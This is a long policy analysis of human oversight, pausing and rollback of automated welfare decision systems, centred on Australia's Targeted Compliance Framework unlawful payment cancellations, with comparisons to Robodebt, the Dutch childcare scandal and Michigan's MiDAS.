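Reviewers need time, and agencies often automate because their staff have too little of it. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a month and each reviewer can spend 140 hours a month on cases. A three-minute check of every decision takes 500 hours, or about four reviewers, but three minutes is hardly enough to open a payslip and compare it with payroll data. A half-hour check takes 5,000 hours, or about 36 reviewers. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite also links time pressure and complex tasks to excessive reliance on software.

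Reviewers also need the facts behind the result. A reviewer who sees only the $800 that the program recorded for Noreen will find the calculation correct and approve it, even though her payslip shows she earned $400. In Allegheny County, staff could look up the correct records even while the software was misreading them, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the good results.

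Hearing officers at later stages also often defer to the algorithm, according to *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to overseeing AI in American public benefits. Some have no other basis for a decision, because the algorithm has replaced the criteria that people used before. Without a standard for how many hours of care someone needs, for example, a hearing officer can't easily say that the algorithm's number is wrong.

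Performance targets can discourage checking too. If managers judge staff by the number of cases they close, an official who spends 20 minutes on a doubtful result falls behind a colleague who approves it at once. The risk of blame also discourages overrides, because someone who wrongly overrides a result has made a visible mistake, while someone who accepts a wrong one can say that the computer made it. Agencies add to this imbalance if they require a written reason for every override but none for an approval. Agencies should keep requiring reasons for overrides, because they help managers find faults, but could also ask for reasons for a random selection of approvals.

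Rewarding staff for overrides would encourage them to change correct results. It is better to hold them responsible for accuracy, whether or not they agree with the program. Earlier studies found that people are less prone to automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions. A formal obstacle doesn't necessarily stop staff from disagreeing with the program. Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels and still rejected a third of them. Polish clerks could reject results on their own but almost never did. The jobs were very different, but the comparison suggests that what staff expect from their supervisors matters at least as much as the procedure.

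Finally, reviewers need skill to catch errors. The hotline staff had learned to assess calls before the county introduced the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues weren't sure that people hired later would do as well. An agency that automates most of its decisions gives new staff little practice in making them. After ten years, it may have reviewers who know how to operate the program but have never decided a claim without it. They would have to make decisions by hand if someone paused the system.

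### Too few people to check

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a US Agriculture Department official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff, Will reports. He was speaking about AI in general, not about decisions on food assistance. He would let AI agents run without a person only if an agency had strong risk management, and he wanted the agents to have minimal privileges on networks that the agency monitors continuously. These security measures are sensible, but they wouldn't reveal that a program had misread someone's wages.

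State agencies, which decide most American benefit claims, will have more work in 2027, when Medicaid and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks. According to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, states are giving some of this work to AI. Florida's lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the 2027 budget. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to make it easier to submit information for unemployment claims. Advocates told Axios that there is little evidence of safeguards.

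Having enough staff doesn't help if none of them understands the program. Kevin De Liban, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*, successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that had reduced home care for thousands of people. He found that for more than a year and a half after the state began using it, nobody on staff could explain how it worked.

Hiring more reviewers in an emergency is difficult. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that claims at state unemployment agencies reached as much as 33 times their normal level during the pandemic. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent between 2020 and 2021. If a state requires a careful human check of every case during such a surge, people wait months for money they need immediately.

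Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that an agency consider presuming people eligible when it can't oversee the system quickly enough. This would protect claimants from the agency's staffing problems, but it could be very expensive. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 percent of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, or $100 billion, went to fraud. A presumption of eligibility seems easier to defend for people already receiving a benefit than for new claimants, because the agency has checked current recipients at least once.

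Deciding every case by hand isn't safe either. Nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice, according to Ho and colleagues. This figure combines wrong decisions with inadequate notices, so it doesn't mean that half of the people refused were entitled to food assistance. But it suggests that human decisions are a poor standard for judging an automated system, because when a reviewer disagrees with the system, the reviewer may be wrong.

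### Testing reviewers as well as software

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies have a legal duty to find out whether human reviewers catch the system's errors. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how much protection someone is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of additional safeguards, and the burden on the government. Weighing the risk of a wrong decision requires some idea of how often one occurs, so Ho and colleagues conclude that testing the combination of people and software is part of due process. They also argue that adopting AI without testing it is probably arbitrary in the legal sense.

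They answer the objection that testing is too hard by pointing to the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, which has long evaluated its telephone help lines and kept doing so as it added machine assistance. Checking a telephone answer is simpler than checking a disability decision, so the example doesn't show that every benefit agency could do the same. Testing can't replace hearings, because even an accurate program leaves some people with a wrong decision to contest, but it can cover people who would never ask for a hearing.

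Martin and colleagues suggest random checks, which they call a "human alongside the loop". These take far less time than reviewing every decision, and they keep staff in practice. But they lead to corrections outside the sample only if the agency acts on what it finds.

Suppose experienced staff decide 400 random cases from the original evidence, without seeing the program's or the reviewer's result, and find that the program got 20 wrong. The agency can be fairly confident that the program's error rate is between 3 and 7 percent. If reviewers wrongly changed 11 of the 380 correct results, the agency also has a good estimate of *f*, about 3 percent. But if reviewers caught six of the 20 errors, *d* could be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent because the sample of errors is so small, and the agency still wouldn't know whether its reviewers were doing more good than harm.

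The agency could estimate *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors. Staff could copy 200 closed cases, put a known mistake into each, and mix them with the reviewers' ordinary work, while making sure that the copies never affect a real payment. If reviewers caught 60 of the 200, *d* would be about 30 percent, give or take six points. The planted mistakes would have to resemble those the program makes, because reviewers may be much better at spotting a missing page than a duplicate employer.

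*Rethinking the Loop* recommends giving staff enough time, rewarding them for good decisions rather than fast ones, and letting them see the original information alongside the program's output. Staff should also be trained to expect mistakes and told about known faults. These proposals fit the evidence from Allegheny County and Poland, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that existing research does not establish which methods work best for benefits.

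One of their suggestions has more direct support. They cite a 2024 experiment in which wrong advice from an AI influenced people less if they saw it after making their own judgement. An agency could therefore hide the program's result until the reviewer has entered a decision. Reviewers would then have to do all the work of deciding each case, which would remove most of the savings from automation. Hiding the result would make more sense for the decisions that can do the most harm, such as cancelling a payment for fraud, or for a random sample of the rest.

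The guide also advises agencies to track overrides and investigate any sudden drop in the rate. A drop could mean that the software has improved or that a new manager has doubled everyone's caseload. If staff keep having to correct the same kind of result, such as home care set too low for people with cerebral palsy, the guide says someone with more authority should fix the program.

Publishing override rates would let outsiders notice a rate as low as Poland's, but the rate alone is easy to misread. Two agencies could each make 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and have staff override 4 percent of results, yet differ in how many of the errors their staff catch.

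| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before review | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong results that staff correct | 350 | 50 |
| Correct results that staff wrongly change | 50 | 350 |
| Override rate | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| Wrong results after review | 200 | 800 |

Agency A's reviewers remove more than half of the errors, while Agency B's reviewers add 300 errors. A useful report would therefore also include the results of independent checks on a sample of overrides and a sample of approvals. Unless approvals were checked, nobody could tell how many errors the reviewers had missed.

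*Compliance Is Not Protection* (Okwei, 2026) proposes regular civil rights audits that would check, among other things, whether staff can override a system and have the training and support to do so. These audits would expose purely formal oversight, but they should also measure how often staff are right, since Agency B's staff might pass every part that concerns their powers and training.

If reviewers fail such a test, the agency could first give them the original records and more time, then test them again. It shouldn't just remove them and leave the decisions to the program. If they still add errors, the agency could limit them to disputed cases and adverse decisions, where their mistakes do less harm, and rely on random checks for the rest. If the program is often wrong and reviewers miss most of its errors, the agency should stop using it for those decisions.

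## Whether a pause works in time

A pause can't undo past decisions, so its value depends on how soon an official orders it and whether it actually stops the harmful decisions. Both were partly a problem in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a rule-based system that cuts job seekers' payments when they miss appointments or other obligations. The head of the department paused some cancellations in July 2024 without waiting for a court, but outside lawyers had raised the problem about ten months earlier.

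### How job seekers lose their payments

The Targeted Compliance Framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on the financial penalties. Contracted organisations called providers supervise most job seekers. About 640,000 people a month had to meet the requirements in late 2024, according to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review DEWR commissioned.

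Someone who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If so, the person enters the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

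People can also lose their payments without entering the Penalty Zone. When someone misses an obligation, the system can suspend their payment until they contact their provider, which DEWR calls reconnecting. If they don't reconnect within four weeks, it can cancel the payment. Many more people lose their payments this way than through the Penalty Zone.

### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* required officials to impose the penalty if a person in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may".

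Suppose Ben, who already had two failures in the Penalty Zone, slept through a morning appointment and turned up that afternoon. A Services Australia officer decided that oversleeping wasn't a reasonable excuse. Under the old law, the officer had to cancel Ben's payment. Under the new law, the officer also had to consider whether losing four weeks' income was an appropriate response to being a few hours late, and could let him keep the payment. The government's explanatory notes to the bill used a similar example.

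The software had no step for this judgement, and Deloitte found no evidence that anyone had ever built one. As soon as the officer recorded that Ben had no excuse, the software cancelled his payment, as it had done in such cases since 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* that the officers weren't making the judgement either.

DEWR had believed the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. The lawyers later said they had not designed it to support automated decisions. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do, and told DEWR it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood there would be no effect on Services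 Australia, and the Ombudsman found no record of further questions. The government introduced the bill a month later.

Every cancellation under this provision between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024 was therefore unlawful. The 985 cancellations affected 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the scheme, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, but about 16 percent of people using the providers' services. Some outlets, including IDM in *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, put the number of people at 9,642. This is a misprint caused by the footnote mark "2" running into the number 964 in the Ombudsman's first report.

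### Why the checks missed it

Both agencies' quality checks tested decisions against the same assumption that was built into the software. DEWR tested each new version against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code. The program passed because it followed those rules, which required a cancellation after a third failure without an excuse.

Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but they believed it supported automatic cancellation, so Ben's case would have looked correct to them. The agency also had a team to investigate serious harm to individuals, but the team looked for signs of poor administration, and a cancellation that followed the usual procedure showed none. DEWR could ask Services Australia for case studies of how it applied penalties, but *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says these probably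 wouldn't have helped.

A test that started from the statute would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. A tester could have marked each place where the Act calls for a judgement and asked to see the screen where an official makes it. There was no such screen for the word "may". The Ombudsman's guidance already advised agencies to start testing from the legislation and to repeat the test after every change to the system. A change in the law needs to trigger a new test too, because the amendment led to no change in the system and so wouldn't have triggered one under that advice.

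### Ten months from warning to pause

External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on the problem. A draft arrived in March 2024, and the department's secretary, Natalie James, paused the cancellations on 4 July. The lawyers didn't finalise their advice until September 2024.

The 964 people lost their payments over about 27 months, or roughly 36 a month. If the rate was even, about 350 of them lost their payments in the ten months between the warning and the pause, including between 110 and 150 after the draft advice arrived. Some of them might have lost their payments even if an official had properly considered their circumstances, but no official did.

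The Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He thought it had enough information by March 2024 and criticised it for leaving job seekers to bear the risk after that. James disagreed in a letter, which DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (July 2025) includes in full. She said the department had treated the question urgently, but that the lawyers had found it hard to establish the facts because several decision-makers and computer systems were involved. In her view, she didn't have advice based on all the relevant facts until July 2024. She regretted that more people had been affected.

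Outsiders can't settle this without reading the draft advice. But by her account, James acted on her lawyers' "strong preliminary views" two months before they finished their advice, so she didn't need certainty. An official should need less evidence to pause cuts than to conclude that past cuts were unlawful, because a mistaken pause does much less harm.

In this case it would also have been cheap. Four weeks' payment for a job seeker with a partner came to about A$1,430 at the 2025 rate, so letting 36 people a month keep that much would have cost around A$51,000 a month, or half a million dollars over the ten months. The real cost would have been somewhat higher, because single people receive more and some people take longer than four weeks to get back on the benefit, but it would still have been tiny for a national welfare system.

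DEWR made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations. It told the Ombudsman on 27 November 2024, almost five months later, and mentioned the pause in published data the next day. James explained it publicly to a Senate committee in February 2025. During those months, people whose payments the system had already cancelled had no official reason to suspect that the decisions were unlawful.

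### The pause spread slowly

DEWR paused one type of decision at a time over a year. Its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* confirms that by October 2025 DEWR had paused every reduction and cancellation for missed obligations.

| Type of decision | Paused | Status after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation after a third failure in the Penalty Zone | 4 July 2024 | Restart expected in early 2027 |
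| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Restart expected in early 2027 |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment in the Penalty Zone | 6 March 2025 | Restart expected in early 2027 |
| Suspension for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Resumed |
| Cancellation for refusing a job | 5 July 2025 | Restart expected in early 2027 |

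The eight-month gap between the first and fourth pauses is hard to justify. The same subsection covers both cancellations and penalties of one or two weeks' payment, and Parliament had changed "must" to "may" for both. Once DEWR knew that nobody was making the required judgement about cancellations, it had good reason to suspect the same of the smaller penalties. When DEWR announced the March 2025 pauses, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS 2025) said the failures behind them had affected more than 10,000 people.

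The gap between the first two pauses may have mattered more. Before the pause, the rules on reconnecting led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year, according to *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement by five groups that advise DEWR on the framework. At that rate, about 18,000 people would have lost their payments in the 12-week gap. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that roughly 310,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled.

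That estimate doesn't show how many people suffered a loss. DEWR said in its October 2025 statement that its previously published data showed a large majority of people who didn't reconnect reported having a job three months later, so many may not have wanted the payment any more. But if four-fifths of 80,000 people had found work, the other 16,000 would have lost a payment they might still have needed.

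The system continued to suspend payments throughout. It suspended payments to about 195,000 people in the last three months of 2024, according to Deloitte. A suspension is easier to reverse than a cancellation, because the person doesn't have to apply again, but it can still leave someone without rent money for a time. DEWR now gives people five days to respond after missing an obligation before their payment stops. The Ombudsman wanted the same protection for people in the Penalty Zone, where suspension was automatic.

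Services Australia didn't change its letters either. On 7 February 2025, seven months after the first pause, it sent a letter about a second failure in the Penalty Zone, warning that another failure could lead to cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this misleading. DEWR didn't update its guidelines for providers until around June 2025, so for almost a year providers worked from instructions describing a penalty that could not lawfully be imposed.

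### The 45 cancellations after the order

*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that 45 people had their payments automatically cancelled after the secretary's decision to pause cancellations. The July pause didn't cover these cases. According to a footnote, the 45 lost their payments under section 42AM, the rule on reconnecting, which DEWR didn't pause until 24 September 2024.

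A DEWR official acting under delegated power ordered that second pause after the department found the system wasn't following the law. One fault was that it counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few to reconnect. DEWR said publicly that it had immediately put processes in place to stop the cancellations. It later told Deloitte that the 45 got through because of errors in those processes, and that it had since added daily manual checks. The department found the errors itself, but only after people had lost their payments.

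The pause stopped almost all of these cancellations. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 20,000 in the last three months of 2024, so the 45 that still went through are roughly one in 440. But many more could have gone through. DEWR's computers send cancellations to Services Australia's computers, which stop the payments. Nothing in the software prevented DEWR's computers from sending a cancellation that the department had paused, so the pause depended on staff intercepting each one.

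Deloitte's first urgent recommendation, in June 2025, was to stop the system from passing on such cancellations. In December 2025, the Ombudsman reported that DEWR was still pausing the third-failure cancellations manually.

### What Deloitte found in the software

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system worked as the law and policy intended. Deloitte concluded it couldn't give any assurance about the system's decisions or the business rules and management checks behind them.

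Programmers had been changing the system since 2018 without an overall plan or, according to Deloitte, a dedicated maintenance budget. They often wrote fixes directly into the code instead of changing the rules meant to control it. This left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code, and no document linked each rule to the law behind it. A change in one place could easily cause an error elsewhere.

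The Ombudsman's timeline shows that DEWR's IT staff discovered in April 2020 that the system was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, and found a related fault in June 2021. The two faults affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not fix them until August and September 2023, and the fixes caused a new fault that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. In another case, the system moved 88 job seekers into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they were capable of meeting the requirements.

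Deloitte nevertheless opposed shutting down the whole framework. It compared the 1,326 people affected by these faults over five years with the more than 640,000 cases the system processed each month, and calculated an error rate below 0.01 percent. It compared this rate with typical error rates of 5 to 6.5 percent for manual data processing.

This comparison is too favourable to the system. Most of those monthly cases involved people who had met their obligations, so there was no penalty for the system to get wrong. The 1,326 figure also excluded the 964 unlawful cancellations, even though every decision of that type was unlawful for 27 months. And typing errors are a poor guide to how often an official would wrongly cancel someone's income.

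Deloitte later confirmed that some of its report's footnotes and references were wrong, and DEWR published a corrected version in October 2025. DEWR replaced that version with another corrected one in February 2026, according to *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), its page for the final report. The errors are embarrassing, but the main findings about the software came from interviews, documents and technical analysis, and DEWR has acted on them.

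### The safeguard that never arrived

The act that changed "must" to "may" also required the secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for technology in employment services. The framework had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The government added this requirement in response to concerns about automation.

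DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023, the secretary delayed them so that they would match the government's planned general rules for automated decisions. A parliamentary committee called for DEWR's rules that November. In August 2025, the Ombudsman found that the secretary still hadn't complied with the law. He thought she could have made the rules and revised them later if they proved inconsistent with the general ones.

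The wider framework is still unfinished, and job seekers went without either set of protections in the meantime, although a department would understandably want to avoid writing the same rules twice. The Ombudsman believed better-developed safeguards of this kind could have reduced the risk of the unlawful cancellations.

DEWR held another public consultation on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when penalties resumed in October, by which time the requirement was four and a half years old.

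### What had to be true before the restart

In his first report, the Ombudsman recommended that cancellations under section 42AF(2) stay paused until the secretary was satisfied that DEWR had fixed the errors and that its policies, processes and systems would ensure future cancellations complied with the law. James accepted this and said she wouldn't resume any reductions or cancellations until the department could clearly show that the process was lawful.

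By August 2026 DEWR had a new secretary, Simon Duggan. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, he announced that cancellations for not reconnecting and suspensions for refusing a job would resume on 26 October if the department successfully completed its checks and system tests. On 19 October he confirmed the restart.

The other penalties are on hold until people are more involved in the decisions. The Point (2026) reports that the government's December 2025 budget update set aside A$44 million to fix known problems in the system, most of it for human decision-makers who consider people's individual circumstances. Shepparton News reports that Duggan told a Senate committee that administering these penalties lawfully again was more complex and needed more time. If cancellations after a third failure resume in early 2027, the pause on them will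 have lasted longer than the 27 months in which they were unlawful.

The money may not help much unless decision-makers also get better information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman watched Services Australia officers interview job seekers and found that the background information from providers was often minimal and generic. The result depended heavily on whether people could explain their circumstances to a stranger. Between July and September 2024, 61 percent of findings that someone wasn't capable of meeting the requirements relied on newly disclosed information. An official deciding whether to cancel Ben's payment can consider his depression only if Ben mentions it or his provider has recorded it.

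The restart condition is also weak because the secretary decides whether the secretary's own department has met it. The five advisory groups said DEWR hadn't adequately shown how its new processes would prevent unlawful decisions. The Antipoverty Centre also objected, in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), that the system could cancel payments without human oversight. It said that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, had refused to say she was confident the system was lawful.

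### Resume, wait or abolish

DEWR argues that it should resume the penalties because Parliament created them and the department has a duty to administer them lawfully. A secretary who suspended a penalty indefinitely would in effect be repealing it. The word "may" allows an official to spare Ben, but it doesn't obviously allow the secretary to spare everyone forever. A temporary pause is much easier to defend, because the department can't exercise its discretion properly until it has a process for doing so.

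Most of the objections raised in October 2026 are reasons to wait. The Digital Protections Framework wasn't in force, and the advisory groups said callers to DEWR's helpline routinely waited more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. Waits that long matter a great deal when people have limited time to reconnect.

Waiting for the digital protections would probably have cost little. If someone hasn't reconnected, their payment is usually already suspended, so the government isn't paying them while the cancellation is on hold. If they have found work, cancellation makes little difference to them or to the budget. If they are ill or homeless, leaving the payment suspended lets them restore it by getting in touch, without a new application.

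The advisory groups want the government to abolish the whole framework, including suspensions. ACOSS called for this in March 2025 and again after the Deloitte review, when it pointed out that the flaws extended to suspensions. The Australian Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026) also attacks the restart. The groups argue that penalties deepen poverty without helping people find work.

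The unlawful cancellations support part of this argument. A department that couldn't run the scheme lawfully for years has to earn back the power to cut people's income, and the high share of First Nations people among those affected is a serious concern. But the Ombudsman and Deloitte examined how the agencies ran the penalties, not whether penalties get people into jobs. The decision to abolish the scheme depends on that evidence too, because even a lawful cancellation could be bad policy.

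### The parts of a working pause

The outside lawyers' first warning that the cancellations might be unlawful could have triggered a pause. It should also have prompted the department to look for other decisions with the same problem. Searching the 2022 amendments for the changed word "may" would have led it from the cancellations to the smaller penalties in the Penalty Zone.

Legal advice needs a deadline, and a pause should be the default if the advice doesn't arrive by then. A 14-day limit would have passed before DEWR formally asked for advice. At the average rate, a pause in early October 2023 would have spared more than 300 people. James was right that lawyers need time to understand a complicated system, but they could have taken that time while people kept their payments.

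Someone must also have authority to order the pause without waiting for the head of the department. The second pause shows that an official below the secretary could act. An agency could let any of several senior officials pause adverse decisions for 28 days, and require the secretary to decide within that time whether to extend the pause. Officials would be more willing to use a short pause because they wouldn't first have to prove that the program was unlawful.

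The order then needs a technical block. DEWR's code is so tangled that rewriting the cancellation rule in a hurry would be risky. It would be safer to put the block where DEWR's computers pass decisions to Services Australia's, so that Services Australia's system rejects any cancellation of a paused type. Programmers could build and test this block before the system launches.

Staff should check every day that the block is working. The check is simple because the number of paused decisions that get through should be zero. If one does get through, staff can restore that person's payment before the rent is due and look for the gap before it lets through another 44.

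The fallback process has to cover people who are already partway through. They need an accurate letter, and providers need new instructions on the day the pause begins. DEWR could also have kept making the third-failure decisions by hand. At 36 a month, even half a day on each case would take 18 working days, or about one full-time official. But recording a failure automatically triggered the cancellation, so blocking that step would have given officials time to make the judgement the law required.

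Finally, the department should publish a restart condition that outsiders can check. For example, it could run the repaired system for a month without affecting anyone's payment, and have independent lawyers examine 300 randomly chosen cancellations that the system would have made. If they found no unlawful ones, the department could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the system's cancellations were unlawful. With 80,000 cancellations a year, a rate just under 1 percent would still mean almost 800 people unlawfully losing their payments, so the lawyers would need to keep checking after the restart.

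## Whether past decisions can be undone

Programmers can often restore the earlier version of a program in an evening. Repaying the people harmed by the faulty version is harder, because the agency has to work out who they are, what each of them should have received, and where to send the difference.

Suppose an agency updates its program with a wrong rule that takes $50 a fortnight from 20,000 people. An official notices ten fortnights later, and programmers restore the old rule overnight. The agency still owes each person $500, or $10 million in total.

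### The steps of a full rollback

The agency should first stop collecting any debts the rule created. Staff have to halt deductions from benefits, stop taking tax refunds and recall files from outside debt collectors, so they need a single list of every debt and who is collecting it. In October 2020 Australia's welfare agencies learned of the problem with income apportionment, the practice of spreading wages evenly across benefit fortnights, as happened to Mei. They stopped raising new debts of this kind in mid-2021. But they didn't pause recovery of existing ones until October 2023, according to the Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025).

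The agency then has to find everyone affected. If the program recorded which version of each rule it applied to each payment, a database search can list the 20,000 people in minutes, including those who no longer receive the benefit. Without such records, the search can take years. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson found in *Accountability in Action* (2023) that three years after learning about apportionment, the Australian agencies still couldn't say how many people it had affected. He accepted that checking every case would be a heavy burden, but not that this excused how little sampling and planning they had done. Services Australia's estimate has risen from about 100,000 debts to 5.5 million, and staff have to open each file to tell which of these really involved apportionment.

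Next, staff rebuild each case as it stood at the time. They need the facts the agency held on that date and the version of the program that was running. An agency that overwrites people's old wages or household details can't do this. Services Australia examined a sample of 614 debts calculated using apportionment, and its files lacked enough wage information to recalculate a third of them. Staff didn't ask employers or banks for the missing information, and might have obtained some of it if they had.

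The agency can then decide each case again under the right rule. A computer can do this for the $50 error, but if the law calls for judgement, an official may have to ask people what their circumstances were years ago. Correcting one payment can also affect another. If someone's housing support depends on their income, the agency has to make sure the $500 doesn't reduce that support.

To repay people, the agency needs their current bank details or, if they have died, the details of whoever handles the estate. It also has to correct records held elsewhere, because a lender may turn down someone whose credit file still includes the false debt, even after the agency has refunded the money. To do this, the agency needs a log of every organisation it sent the wrong information to, including debt collectors, the tax office and prosecutors.

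The agency should tell affected people about the error as soon as it has identified them, because some may be borrowing money to pay a debt they don't owe. A later letter should include the old and new figures, the reason for the change and instructions for disputing it. The agency should also compensate people for losses that the refund doesn't cover, such as overdraft fees. Its own records usually don't show these losses, so it needs evidence from the people affected.

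A learned model complicates several of these steps. Suppose a fraud model wrongly used nationality to help choose 1,000 people for investigation. Programmers retrain it without nationality, and 300 of the 1,000 drop off the list. If they retrain it with slightly different settings, 320 might drop off, and some of the original 300 might stay on. The agency can't know exactly whom the discrimination affected, so it should probably reopen all 1,000 cases and have officials decide them from the evidence.

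Wrong decisions can also affect the next model. If the agency recorded 200 of those people as fraudsters because they didn't answer a letter, a model trained on its records will learn to flag similar people as likely fraudsters. The agency has to correct those records and retrain the model, which it can do reliably only if it kept a list of the cases used in training.

### Automatic repayment or claims

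In the $50 case, the agency can calculate what it owes from its own records. If it has working bank details for 18,000 of the 20,000 people, it can pay out $9 million without anyone applying, then look for the other 2,000. If it instead invites claims and only a tenth of those affected apply, it repays $1 million and keeps $9 million, so it saves money when a confusing form puts people off. Those who miss out are likely to include people who are ill, have moved, or don't want to deal with the agency again.

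Claims let people report losses the agency doesn't know about, and reduce the risk of sending money to an old account. These are good reasons to use claims for compensation, but weaker reasons to use them for refunds, because the agency already knows how much it took.

The Australian government used both methods for Robodebt. It began refunding debts in July 2020, and most people didn't have to apply. In the settlement that November, it agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. About 381,000 people had paid some or all of an unlawful debt. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) values the first package at more than A$1.8 billion, which appears to include debts the government cancelled before people paid them. The A$112 million reached people in 2022, up to seven years after the scheme began.

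The royal commission later uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen, and in 2024 two claimants challenged the settlement as too low. The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. It provides another A$475 million in compensation, but this time people had to register. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 people affected did so. That is 28 percent, so most of the people affected won't receive anything from the second settlement. Low registration doesn't save the Australian government money, because the total is fixed and fewer people share it, but at the same rate the agency in the $50 case would repay $2.8 million.

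The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out two ways to claim. People who had paid a debt based wholly on averaging could choose a fixed payment, which the claimants' lawyers proposed setting at between A$750 and A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The assessment could award up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience linked to a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for physical or psychiatric injury. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. By then, someone who became ill over a debt in early 2017 will have waited more than 11 years. The lawyers also proposed that A$71.25 million of the compensation go to the company that had funded the case.

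From the end of 2020, the Dutch government offered a flat payment of €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefits scandal. This spared parents from proving every loss to an office that had already demanded too many documents. But the office still had to check who qualified, and almost 70,000 parents applied. By early 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Parents who had lost more than €30,000 needed a further assessment, and many waited years for it. A smaller automatic refund, followed by individual claims, might have paid parents with the clearest cases sooner, but the office's poor records would have made that difficult too.

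Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings made under its automated system, MiDAS, and had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. People whose wages or tax refunds the state had seized also sued for damages. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay several thousand of them a total of $20 million, seven years after it stopped letting the system make fraud findings on its own.

### Compensation for cancelled job seekers

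Some of the people whose payments Australia's job-seeker system unlawfully cancelled have received compensation. The Point reports that DEWR, the employment department, recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and that 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, about A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks' payment. These figures seem to concern the 964 people who lost their payments after a third failure in the Penalty Zone, so about a third of that group had no recommendation for immediate compensation.

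The much larger group who may have lost payments through other faults will have to claim compensation. In the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the government promised compensation targeted at those "most likely to have experienced detriment". Officials will consider whether a person had found a job, earned too much to qualify, or was receiving a different payment at the time. In August 2026, two years after the first pause, the department was still identifying people and had not begun inviting claims.

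Services Australia can reasonably distinguish between someone who had started a full-time job and someone who had no income. But it receives payroll data from employers, so it could itself identify many of the people who had no earnings. It could pay them for the missing weeks without an application and invite claims only for further losses.

The money will come from the Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration, which lets Australian agencies pay for harm caused by their mistakes. The scheme is discretionary, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman says it is generally a last resort. The Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) announced the results of an investigation into this scheme and two other remedies, debt waivers and special "act of grace" payments. The investigation covered Services Australia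 and the departments of Home Affairs, Finance, and Foreign Affairs and Trade.

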